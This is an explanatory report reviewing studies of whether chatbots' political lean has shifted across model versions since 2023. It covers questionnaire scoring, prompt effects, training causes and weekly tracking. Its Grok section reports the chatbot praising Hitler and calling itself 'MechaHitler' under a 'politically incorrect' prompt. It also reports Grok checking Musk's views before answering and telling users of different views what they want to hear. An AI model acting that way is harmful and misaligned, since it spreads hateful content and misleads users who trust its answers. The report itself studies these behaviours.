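# Has the political lean of chatbots shifted? Evidence across model versions since 2023

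## What counts as a shift, and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text. Many people now ask them about politics. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally. Researchers started giving chatbots political questionnaires within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The answers were mostly left of centre, a baseline that David Rozado found across many models. But companies replace their models every few months, so this finding may not hold for later ones. The early evidence is also narrow. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed twelve studies that had used the most popular questionnaire.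 All twelve tested some version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from that first period, and only five tested anything else.

In this report, a model's political lean is the side its answers favour on average, as scored by a stated test. Drift is a change in that measured lean, either between versions or within one service over time. A new version can differ from an old one in which side it takes, how often it takes a side, and how well it helps users from opposing camps, but a single score does not separate these differences.

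A Swedish study shows how far they can come apart. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write about 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. When the request favoured neither side, OpenAI's GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the issues. The Chinese model DeepSeek did so on only 11, and on 38 it mostly supported the proposition. Yet when the researchers asked for a text on a particular side, every model mostly delivered that side on at least 97 percent of the propositions. So DeepSeek often took a position unasked and would still argue the opposite on request. Even-handedness means giving requests from opposing sides equally good help, and a model can have it while having a lean. (The Swedish figures count only whether the text took the requested side. They don't show whether the two texts were equally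 good.)

A model's willingness to take a side can also change at the same time as the side it takes. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. They found a small movement to the right and more hedging, which means answering without taking a side or softening the side taken.

### The Political Compass Test

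Much of the argument about drift rests on one online quiz, the Political Compass Test. Liu and colleagues used it when they reported a move to the right across versions of OpenAI's models. The quiz has 62 statements about the economy, personal values, wider society, religion, sex, and one's country and the world, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree, or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The site turns the answers into two coordinates, each from -10 to +10. One runs from economic left to economic right, the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

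The site keeps its scoring formula secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a formula to the coordinates that came back. It is a plain sum. On each axis,

$$C = b + \sum_q w_q(a_q)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w_q(a_q)$ is the number of points that answer $a_q$ to statement $q$ carries. Only 18 statements count on the economic axis and 43 on the social one; one counts on neither. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. (Eighteen times 1.11 is almost exactly 20, the full width of the scale.) So the economic score, the one people usually mean by "left" and "right", depends on a handful of heavily weighted answers.

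Because the formula counts the strength of an answer as well as its direction, a score can move even when no opinion has changed sides. Suppose a simplified test has ten statements, and a strong left-wing answer scores -2, a mild one -1, a mild right-wing one +1 and a strong one +2. An old version gives ten strong left-wing answers and averages -2. A new version gives ten mild left-wing answers and averages -1, so its score has moved halfway to the centre although every answer is still left-wing. Another new version gives six strong left-wing answers, two mild ones and two strong right-wing ones. It also averages -1, but two of its answers have changed sides. Telling these cases apart requires the individual answers, because the average is the same in both.

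A simple instruction can produce the softening pattern in a real model. Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to answer as a centrist. On the economic statements, the share of "strongly" answers fell from 61 to 21 percent, while the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71 to 64 percent. On the social statements, the "strongly" share fell from 57 to 26 percent, while the libertarian share barely changed, from 70 to 71 percent.

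A score near zero is also ambiguous because random answers can produce it. The smallest Gemma 3 model scored near the centre, and its answers pointed left exactly half the time, as expected from random answers. In both model families that Debevc and colleagues tested, larger models leaned left-libertarian more consistently. A more capable successor could therefore score further left than its predecessor just because it responds more reliably to the content of the statements. This is probably a minor problem for the largest commercial models, but it matters for comparisons with earlier, weaker models.

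Political lean is also hard to measure because a chatbot may not answer the questions. Ten of the twelve studies in Röttger and colleagues' review used forced choice, meaning prompts that make the model pick one of the listed options. Röttger and colleagues tested four OpenAI snapshots (dated, fixed versions of a model), two of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4, without forcing a choice. Three gave no valid answer to any of the 62 statements, and the fourth gave one. Most responses were disclaimers that an AI has no personal opinions, often followed by arguments for both sides. When prompts ordered the models to choose, the GPT-3.5 snapshots answered at least 80 percent of the statements, but the orders had little effect on GPT-4. Comparing the two generations therefore requires much more forceful prompts for GPT-4, and forcing a choice itself changes the answers.

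The prompt's wording matters about as much. GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 on the economic axis and -1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but the same snapshot scored -3.2 and -4.4 when told to "state your opinion". That gap is bigger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. When Röttger and colleagues asked for short opinion pieces instead of multiple-choice answers, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements. Two thirds of the changes that affected the economic axis were from left to right.

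GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, but its position within that quarter varied. That variation is tolerable when claiming that the model is left of centre, but it is a much bigger problem when claiming drift, which usually means a change in position.

Averaging over many wordings helps, and Debevc and colleagues did this with 300 prompt set-ups per model, but it can't remove every effect. Switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen 3, a Chinese model family, moved its economic score 0.33 points to the left, though the two modes also ran with different settings. Researchers who compare an older model that answers at once with a newer one that reasons first could mistake the effect of that difference for a political shift.

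### What can move a lean between versions

Raw training text is the obvious possible source of the lean. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and found between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88, and most models already showed this link before any further training. This is only a correlation, but it could explain why so many models start out on the left. It explains change less well, because the different collections of raw text held very similar stances, so swapping one for another may have little effect.

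Post-training, the training that follows the initial learning from text, is a better candidate. It shapes how a model answers and what it declines, and usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model has judged better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) set out to find which stage fixes a model's stances. They trained four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, saved copies during training, and asked the copies 550 questions on eleven topics. GPT-4o served as the grader model (a language model that scores another model's answers) and sorted the replies into support, neutral and oppose.

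Fine-tuning quickly produced most of the shift. WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, is mostly neutral in tone. Training on it raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share got close to its peak within the first 9 percent of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset full of agreeable answers, became no more neutral and 15 points more supportive of immigration. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, and the political changes were a side effect.

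Preference optimisation then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which seems a bit strong, since their own figures include a 27-point rise in supportive answers on climate change under one method. They attribute the small effect to standard training pairs, whose two answers tend to differ in style but hardly at all in stance. When they built 9,453 pairs with opposing stances, two of the three methods they tried shifted the models, while the third, which penalises straying from the fine-tuned model, barely did. These findings come from small models and public datasets, and the big labs don't publish their training recipes. But if the findings carry over, a company could change its chatbot's lean, or how readily it shows one, by replacing a batch of example answers for reasons unrelated to politics.

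A company can also change a model's answers without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Metaxa and Engler note that companies disclose these changes inconsistently. A consumer app and the API, which developers use, can have different system prompts even when both run the same model.

Chatbots' refusal rules also change. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had announced. But GPT-4.1 refused far more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 started refusing text on medication abortion that September, both without any announcement. Such refusals can change a model's measured political lean. If a model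 used to give left-wing answers on abortion and now gives none, and the researcher drops the missing answers, its average moves right.

### Ordinary variation

Chatbots give somewhat different answers to the same question from one hour to the next, so a difference between versions is weak evidence of a shift unless it exceeds the variation within a single version. In an early study of how answers vary over time, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024. The most useful measure of this variation in current chatbots comes from Vasilyev (2026), *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. For the 30 days up to 12 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Vasilyev queried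 five chatbot set-ups twice a day through their consumer apps: Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort levels. Each scored the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions, from Obama to Trump's second term, on a scale from -5 to +5, and of 15 imaginary reforms on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 16,500 judgments.

On the presidential actions, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per item for the Claude and Gemini set-ups and by 0.55 for Mistral. After 25 days, the difference grew to between 0.46 and 0.62 for all but Mistral, which reached about 1.0. Different models run on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88, except for the two Opus settings, which differed by only 0.38. So waiting 25 days usually changed a judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot.

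Vasilyev found three exceptions, when the service behind an unchanged name seems to have changed. Mistral moved the account to a new system in late September. The visible signs were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one, but the scores also became milder and the stated confidence fell from about 4 to 3 out of 5. On five days in mid-September, Opus 5 gave far more scores of exactly zero than usual (8 and 14 percent at the two effort levels, against 2.5 percent or less), then went back to normal. Sonnet 5's comments and ratings of the reforms changed on the same days that it reported a different knowledge cutoff. A researcher who tested Opus 5 once during those five days and once in October would have recorded a shift in a supposedly unchanged model.

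These numbers should be used with care as a threshold. They are average gaps on single items, where a rise on one action and a fall on another both count as movement. In a lean score the two would partly cancel, so the score should vary less. Vasilyev also asked about the consequences of policies, which is not a standard test of lean. But the same method can be applied to lean, by running the old and new versions many times on different days and checking whether the difference between them is larger than the spread within each.

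### A second instrument

A shift that passes that check may still be an artifact of the questionnaire. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of the national parliament. All 66 models were left of the parliament's average. Barmettler then had nine flagship models vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026, based on the government's official summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on nearly all of them in the main version of the test, which left eight models.

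Those eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but agreed with the Centre party 22 points more on the referendums. The correlation between a party's position from left to right and a model's agreement with it averaged -0.77 on the questionnaire, a clear tilt to the left, and +0.34 on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would favour in the referendums.

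The models' votes may not reflect centrist politics. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties back more proposals for change, as Barmettler points out, so a model that mostly votes no will end up further from them whatever its politics. Models may also be recalling the results. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 98 percent of the votes, and if the centre parties tend to be on the winning side, a model that recalls results will look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but had few such votes to check.

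A shift on one questionnaire shows only that answers to that questionnaire changed, unless a different kind of test also finds it. In Barmettler's data, twelve pairs of older and newer versions took Smartvote; six moved left and six moved right. With so few pairs, the test had only about a 39 percent chance of detecting a trend even if three quarters of all models were moving the same way. None of the older versions voted in the referendums, so the data allow no comparison over time there.

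## The case that chatbots have moved right

In early 2025, several news sites reported that ChatGPT was shifting to the right. They were covering *"Turning right"?*, a paper by Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), who gave the Political Compass Test to successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hedrih (2025) reports in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* that the team used the API, kept earlier answers from influencing later ones, and left randomness at its default setting. They also sent the prompts from three accounts, in case the model responded differently to different users.

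Press accounts disagree about how much data this produced. Hedrih reports 3,000 responses from each model, and Desmarais, in *ChatGPT may be shifting 'rightward' in political bias, study finds*, writes that the team repeated the questions over 3,000 times with each. ZME Science reports just over 3,000 responses across all versions. The amount also depends on what counts as a response, since 3,000 answers to single statements would make only about 48 runs of the 62-statement quiz, while 3,000 completed quizzes would contain 186,000 answers. Either is probably enough to detect a one-point shift on the test's 20-point scale.

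Every version stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but the newer ones scored further right. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* quotes Liu and colleagues as finding a "clear and statistically significant" shift on economic and social issues. On the test's social axis, moving "right" means becoming less libertarian. GPT-3.5 moved significantly more than GPT-4.

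ZME Science names GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 as the older version and GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and GPT-4-1106 as the newer ones. The last four digits are a month and a day, so these snapshots date from June and November 2023. OpenAI had finished even the newer ones about a year before the November 2024 election. This rules out the explanation many readers probably had in mind in early 2025, that the shift came from technology companies courting Donald Trump as he returned to office.

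Liu and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might have changed the training data or adjusted its moderation filters for political topics, or that the shift might be an "emergent" side effect that nobody designed. But Hedrih also quotes them as saying that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets", which seems to conflict with the first explanation. OpenAI doesn't disclose those datasets, so it is hard to see how outsiders could confirm or rule out that cause.

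They also suggested that the models learn from their users and so might reflect a wider shift in society. GPT-3.5 had more users and moved more, which seems to fit, but a comparison of two model families is very weak evidence that the number of users matters. A snapshot does not change when people talk to it, and the API does not carry over earlier conversations. Users could have influenced the November snapshots only if OpenAI had trained those snapshots on their conversations. That is possible, but the cause would then be the company's choice of training data.

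### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

A slightly earlier study, *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024), found a difference in the same direction between the two families. The researchers ran the Political Compass Test 100 times on a March 2023 snapshot of each. GPT-3.5 averaged -6.59 on the economic axis and -6.07 on the social axis. GPT-4 averaged -5.40 and -4.73, which is 1.2 and 1.3 points closer to the centre.

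Weber and colleagues call this difference negligible, though it is highly significant in their own test (p < 0.001 on both axes). In a random pair of runs, one from each model, the GPT-4 run has about a 91 percent chance of being further right on the economic axis and a 95 percent chance of being less libertarian on the social one. "Negligible" fairly describes only the size of the gap, which is about 6 or 7 percent of the scale. Rewording the prompt moved GPT-3.5 further than that in tests by Röttger and colleagues. The two snapshots came out within two weeks of each other, so the result compares two products available at the same time more than it shows a trend.

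GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 31 percent of the time, and GPT-4 only 3 percent, yet both models agreed with 37 percent of the statements. This is probably the softening described earlier. Some opinions may still have changed sides, because these shares pool the ordinary runs with runs in which the researchers assigned the model a political role.

Softening could account for the whole economic shift. If answers softened as much in the ordinary runs as in the pooled ones, about five of the 18 economic answers went from strong to mild. Each step between neighbouring answers changes the score by very roughly 0.37 points, a third of the average distance between the extremes. If all five softened answers were left-wing, the score would move about 1.9 points to the right, more than the 1.2 points GPT-4 moved.

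The model's ability to play an assigned political role changed more clearly. When told to answer as an authoritarian left-winger, GPT-3.5 scored -2.95 on the social axis, well inside the libertarian half, while GPT-4 scored +2.21, on the authoritarian side. GPT-4 landed in the correct quarter of the chart for all four roles.

The same group later extended the comparison to two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 answers using dated versions and several prompt wordings. They report clear political shifts between versions, with newer models appearing less left-leaning. Their research centre, RC Trust, is more cautious in its announcement, *Tracking AI bias as language models evolve* (2026), which says that "some newer versions" appear "somewhat less strongly aligned with certain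 political positions".

The 4,000 answers are probably completed questionnaires. In the 2024 study, each model took two questionnaires (one political, one on personality) 100 times in each of five roles, which makes 1,000 per model, and four models would make 4,000. If so, only about 100 political runs per model measure its ordinary lean. That is plenty to detect a difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, but even a larger sample would not settle whether the difference is a change of side or further softening.

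### The language of the test

These comparisons used the test in English, and an Argentine study suggests that the choice of language can reverse the result. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass Test, with the statements in shuffled order, then repeated the exercise in French. The table shows the economic scores. The French scores are the English scores plus the French–English differences reported in the paper.

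| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | -2.77 | -1.72 | -0.52 |
| GPT-4o | -1.86 | -2.15 | -2.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | -3.65 | -3.34 | -3.75 |

The direction of the shift between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o depends on the test language. Tests in English show a move of 0.9 points to the right, while tests in Spanish and French show moves to the left of 0.4 and 2 points. For GPT-3.5, switching from English to Spanish changed the economic score by 1.05 points, or 88 percent of the average gap between the three models in English.

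GPT-5.2 scored furthest left in all three languages, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Aksoy and colleagues. It was also the most libertarian on the social axis in English and Spanish. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similar results from Tracking AI, a site that gives current models a political compass test. The newer GPT-5.6 is the furthest left of all models on both axes of that test, and GPT-4o is one of the most moderate.

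But the Argentine averages measure something slightly different from what Aksoy and colleagues measured. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran each model in six roles, one neutral and five based on Argentine political identities, from supporters of the left-populist Kirchners to libertarian supporters of President Javier Milei. Each score in the table averages all six roles, with three runs per role. A model's average therefore depends on how well it plays the roles as well as on its ordinary lean. This kind of averaging can blur differences between models. In Weber and colleagues' data, averaging over their five roles shrinks the economic gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 1.2 points to about 0.4.

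GPT-3.5's French score is hard to interpret. The model was close to the centre on the economic axis and only 1.6 points from it on the social axis. It may really answer differently in French, or it may be a weaker model answering almost at random in a language it handles less well. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also acknowledge that the official translations may not be equivalent, and that they can't separate the effect of the translation from the effect of the model.

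This does not make the English results false. If a study compares only English answers, language cannot have created the difference it finds. But that difference may not exist in other languages, so such a study could support at most the claim that ChatGPT has moved right in English.

### Weekly tracking at three companies

The evidence above concerns only OpenAI. *Changing Tunes*, a 36-week study of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, is the main evidence that other mainstream chatbots have moved right too. Nogueira and colleagues drew 200 questions on twelve topics from real regulatory changes. The answers were generally neutral throughout but moved slightly to the right. The shift was stronger for certain topics and models, and it often coincided with the release of a new version.

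That timing supports the view that companies' updates cause drift. If chatbots were absorbing their users' opinions, one would expect gradual movement between releases. However, according to Vasilyev's summary, Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and abrupt steps in daily tests during the 2024 US election season, and only some of the steps matched known updates.

Some of the movement could come from the choice of questions. The factual answer to a question about a tariff or a rule can change when the government changes the policy, and a newer version's training data covers more of these changes. The increase in hedging could also pull a slightly left-of-centre score towards the middle. Neither explanation rules out a real shift in lean, but the movement is so small that minor effects like these could account for it.

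### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a different case because its owner publicly announced he would change its answers. xAI's leadership had presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too "woke". Timoneda (2026) recounts in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that the leadership promised to make Grok more neutral in 2023, after an early audit found that it leaned left.

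The best-documented changes came in the summer of 2025. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes one from July, when a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI rewrote the system prompt the same month to tell Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and that users complained of a tilt to the right.

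The New York Times measured the effect of xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt, as The Decoder reports in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions were further right than the May version's, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination.

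Grok's answer to whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 changed between May and July. The 16 May version declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, Grok described right-wing violence as deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and again promised a fix. On 6 July, xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and under that prompt it associated the left with more violent incidents.

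After xAI instructed Grok to be politically incorrect, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* notes that the update immediately after this episode was the one exception to the rightward trend. By 11 July new instructions had resumed the trend, and on 15 July xAI restored an earlier "politically incorrect" prompt.

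Brookings says fine-tuning most likely caused Grok's shift, but the Times comparison points to the system prompt. The reporters reproduced the shift by swapping prompts. When they tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions, its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Retraining may have contributed to the shift the public saw, since xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week of July. Before answering, Grok 4 often looked up what Musk had said on the subject, according to AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025). A model that does this can reflect its owner's politics without any instruction to lean right.

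Brookings also ran its own tests, using the same prompt wording that Rozado used in 2024. On the Political Compass Test, Grok was clearly further right than in Rozado's results. But on the Political Typology Quiz, a 16-question test from the Pew Research Center, Grok came out as an "establishment liberal", which is on the left. Brookings treats this as a sign of how limited such quizzes are. Both results can still be right, because a model can move a long way to the right and remain left of centre.

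Grok's later scores have been uneven too. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Only Grok's average was on the conservative side, at -7.8. Its scores varied so much between scenarios (standard deviation 31) that this average is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Timoneda's comparison of two Grok releases suggests that such unevenness arises partly because Grok's answers depend on who is asking. Scripted users first revealed their views on abortion in small talk, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations per type of user with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 that July. A grader model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), excluding those in which Grok took no position.

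Grok 3 rarely took a position until it was pressed a second time, and then it mostly agreed with users on both sides. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 answered more readily and no longer agreed with liberals. Its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 4.7 at the first question and 3.9 by the last. It still agreed with conservatives, averaging 3.6 for moderate ones and 0.8 for strong ones.

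A conventional lean score would have missed nearly all of this shift. If a refusal counts as a neutral 5, the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72, a difference of less than half a point. Most of the shift is in how Grok treats liberal users, which a questionnaire wouldn't detect if it included no information about the person asking.

The comparison is narrower than the rest of Timoneda's study, covering only abortion and relying on a single grader, GPT-5.5. Timoneda did not register a plan for it in advance. It can't show whether xAI intended the change, although the direction matches Musk's public statements. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the comparison on other topics.

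## The case that most chatbots have stayed left of centre

The newer snapshots in Liu and colleagues' study were still left of centre, so a study that also finds today's chatbots left of centre doesn't contradict it. Such a finding does count against the stronger claim, suggested by the headlines, that mainstream chatbots were becoming conservative. A few studies do conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, because they place newer models to the left of older ones.

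### Rozado's three rounds

Much of the evidence comes from David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models eleven political questionnaires, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged -3.69 on the economic axis and -4.19 on the social axis. Most of the other questionnaires also put most models left of centre. The clear exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the models as centrist.

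Rozado used forced-choice questions and repeated a question up to ten times when a model didn't pick an option. GPT-4 gave no usable answer in about a third of attempts, mostly because it replied that it had no political preferences.

Rozado did not design the 2024 study to show drift, and it can't, because it leaves out successive versions of the same model. Rozado excluded them to keep the sample varied. The example given is GPT-3.5-0613 and GPT-3.5-1106, the pair in Liu and colleagues' study.

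A year later, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tried to get away from multiple choice, since people rarely use chatbots that way. The report, for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, combined four methods:

- Rozado compared the models' wording with that of members of Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party. Every chat model's text was closer to the Democrats' speech.
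- GPT-4o-mini graded the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For every chat model, most were left-leaning.
- The same grader rated the tone of texts about 290 public figures. The models tended to write more warmly about figures on the left.
- On three questionnaires, the chat models scored left of centre on average on both axes.

Rozado acknowledges that the phrase count has a weakness, since Democratic phrases such as "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". But that doesn't affect the other three methods, and their agreement makes it hard to attribute the whole lean to the format of one quiz.

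Rozado then averaged the four results and ranked 20 chat models from least to most biased. All of them leaned left, so a higher number means further left. GPT-3.5 Turbo came 10th, GPT-4 Turbo 15th and GPT-4o 17th, the opposite of the order Weber and colleagues' results would suggest. At Anthropic, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet (6th) was slightly less biased than Claude 3 Opus (8th).

Some of this may reflect ability more than politics. The three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 ranked 4th, 9th and 11th, from smallest to largest, and the least biased model was a tiny version of Google's Gemma. Debevc and colleagues found the same pattern. Ability may also partly explain why GPT-4o ranks above GPT-3.5, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a strong model for its time, doesn't fit this pattern. The ranks also don't show how large the gaps between models are.

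In a short 2025 update, Rozado gave the newest models four popular questionnaires. The models still scored left of centre, with Grok 3 nearest the middle.

Chatbots mostly scored left of centre in all three rounds, but the results are a poor guide to whether they shifted, because the models and the mix of tests changed each time. If every model had moved a full point to the right on the Political Compass Test after the first round, the average would still have been about -2.7, which is left of centre.

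### The Brookings retest

Brookings made a more direct comparison by reusing Rozado's 2024 prompt wording on newer chatbots. The retest dates from late 2025, because it includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September. Brookings tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, plus two chatbots from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. It asked each question of the Political Compass Test and Pew's Political Typology Quiz three times, in a fresh chat window, and kept the most frequent answer. If a chatbot refused, it was told up to five times to choose an option.

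One analysis found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had meaningfully shifted to suit the new politics in Washington. When these chatbots did answer, their responses still leaned left.

The retest's finding of no change covers only the questions the chatbots answered. Gemini kept refusing, on the grounds that an AI has no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered, always adding context about the debate, but Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often. When it did pick an option, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the user insisted. The finding therefore rests mainly on ChatGPT, Llama and an older Claude. For Gemini and the newest Claude, the retest shows a reluctance to answer, which is compatible with almost any lean.

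The comparison is also fairly rough. Brookings used the consumer apps, whereas Rozado used a mix of APIs and web interfaces, and three answers per question are too few to detect a small shift. A one-point move, the size of the difference Weber and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could easily have gone unnoticed. The retest does make a large move by ChatGPT or Llama unlikely.

Arya is an example of a large move to the right. It scored as a "faith and flag conservative", the furthest right of Pew's categories, and was the most conservative of the seven on both axes of the Political Compass Test. It also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the questions. Truth Search, by contrast, scored on the left on both quizzes even though it cited conservative outlets. It runs on Perplexity, a general-purpose AI search engine, and Truth Social seems to have changed little besides the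 sources.

Public perception, like questionnaire results, places the 2025 models on the left. *AI's Political Architecture*, from Free Systems, describes a study, done with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, of how Americans perceive the answers of models released by late summer 2025. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost all the models. Respondents judged Grok the most left-wing, despite the changes xAI had been making to it.

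### Movement in both directions

The strongest evidence against a general move to the right comes from a study that found newer models further left. *POW*, short for "Political Overton Windows" (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025), borrows the idea of the Overton window, the range of views that people consider acceptable to express. The researchers had models write a short essay on each statement in the Political Compass Test, rather than asking them to agree or disagree. GPT-3.5 Turbo then graded how far each essay agreed with the statement. In a check on 248 essays, its grades matched the researchers' on direction about 90 percent of the time.

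They also told each model to argue from eight extreme political positions and measured how much of the chart its essays covered. These are the results for OpenAI and Google's Gemini family:

| Model | Economic | Social | Share of chart covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | -3.0 | -6.4 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4 | -0.6 | -0.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | -0.7 | -3.1 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | -0.4 | -3.2 | 56.8 |
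| GPT-5-mini | -6.2 | -6.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | -6.6 | -6.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | -2.3 | -2.1 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | -1.9 | -3.6 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | -5.1 | -5.1 | 67.5 |

Both families moved towards the centre and then back to the left. On the economic axis, comparing only GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 shows a shift of 2.4 points to the right, while comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini shows one of 5.8 points to the left.

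Azzopardi and Moshfeghi conclude that later models from most providers are more left-leaning and liberal. Meta's models fit this conclusion best, with Llama 2, 3 and 4 scoring -2.0, -4.6 and -6.4 on the economic axis. For OpenAI and Google, whether the later model is further left depends on which two versions one compares.

The last OpenAI step is also not a like-for-like comparison, because the table sets GPT-5-mini, the small version of GPT-5, beside larger models. It ran with more randomness too, since its randomness can't be set to zero as it was for the others. Small size alone probably wouldn't push a model left, given that smaller models scored nearer the centre in Debevc and colleagues' tests, but OpenAI may train its small models differently. The Gemini comparison has a similar problem, since Google's Flash models are lighter than its Pro models.

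The researchers also did not repeat the essays enough to show how much a single version varies. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same pair of scores, which looks like an error, so the Claude results are best left aside.

Still, this is the third test in which a GPT-5 model scored further left than GPT-4o, after Levy Yeyati and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 and Tracking AI's for GPT-5.6. Aksoy and colleagues are in the minority in finding newer OpenAI models less left-leaning. The evidence for GPT-4o itself is inconsistent. It is almost at the economic centre in the essay test, but among the most left-leaning models in Rozado's combined ranking.

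The last column of the table shows that OpenAI's newer models would argue for a much wider range of positions when told to, which a lean score doesn't measure. So although GPT-5-mini's default moved left, a conservative user who asks for a conservative essay might well find the newer model more helpful.

### The Washington Post test

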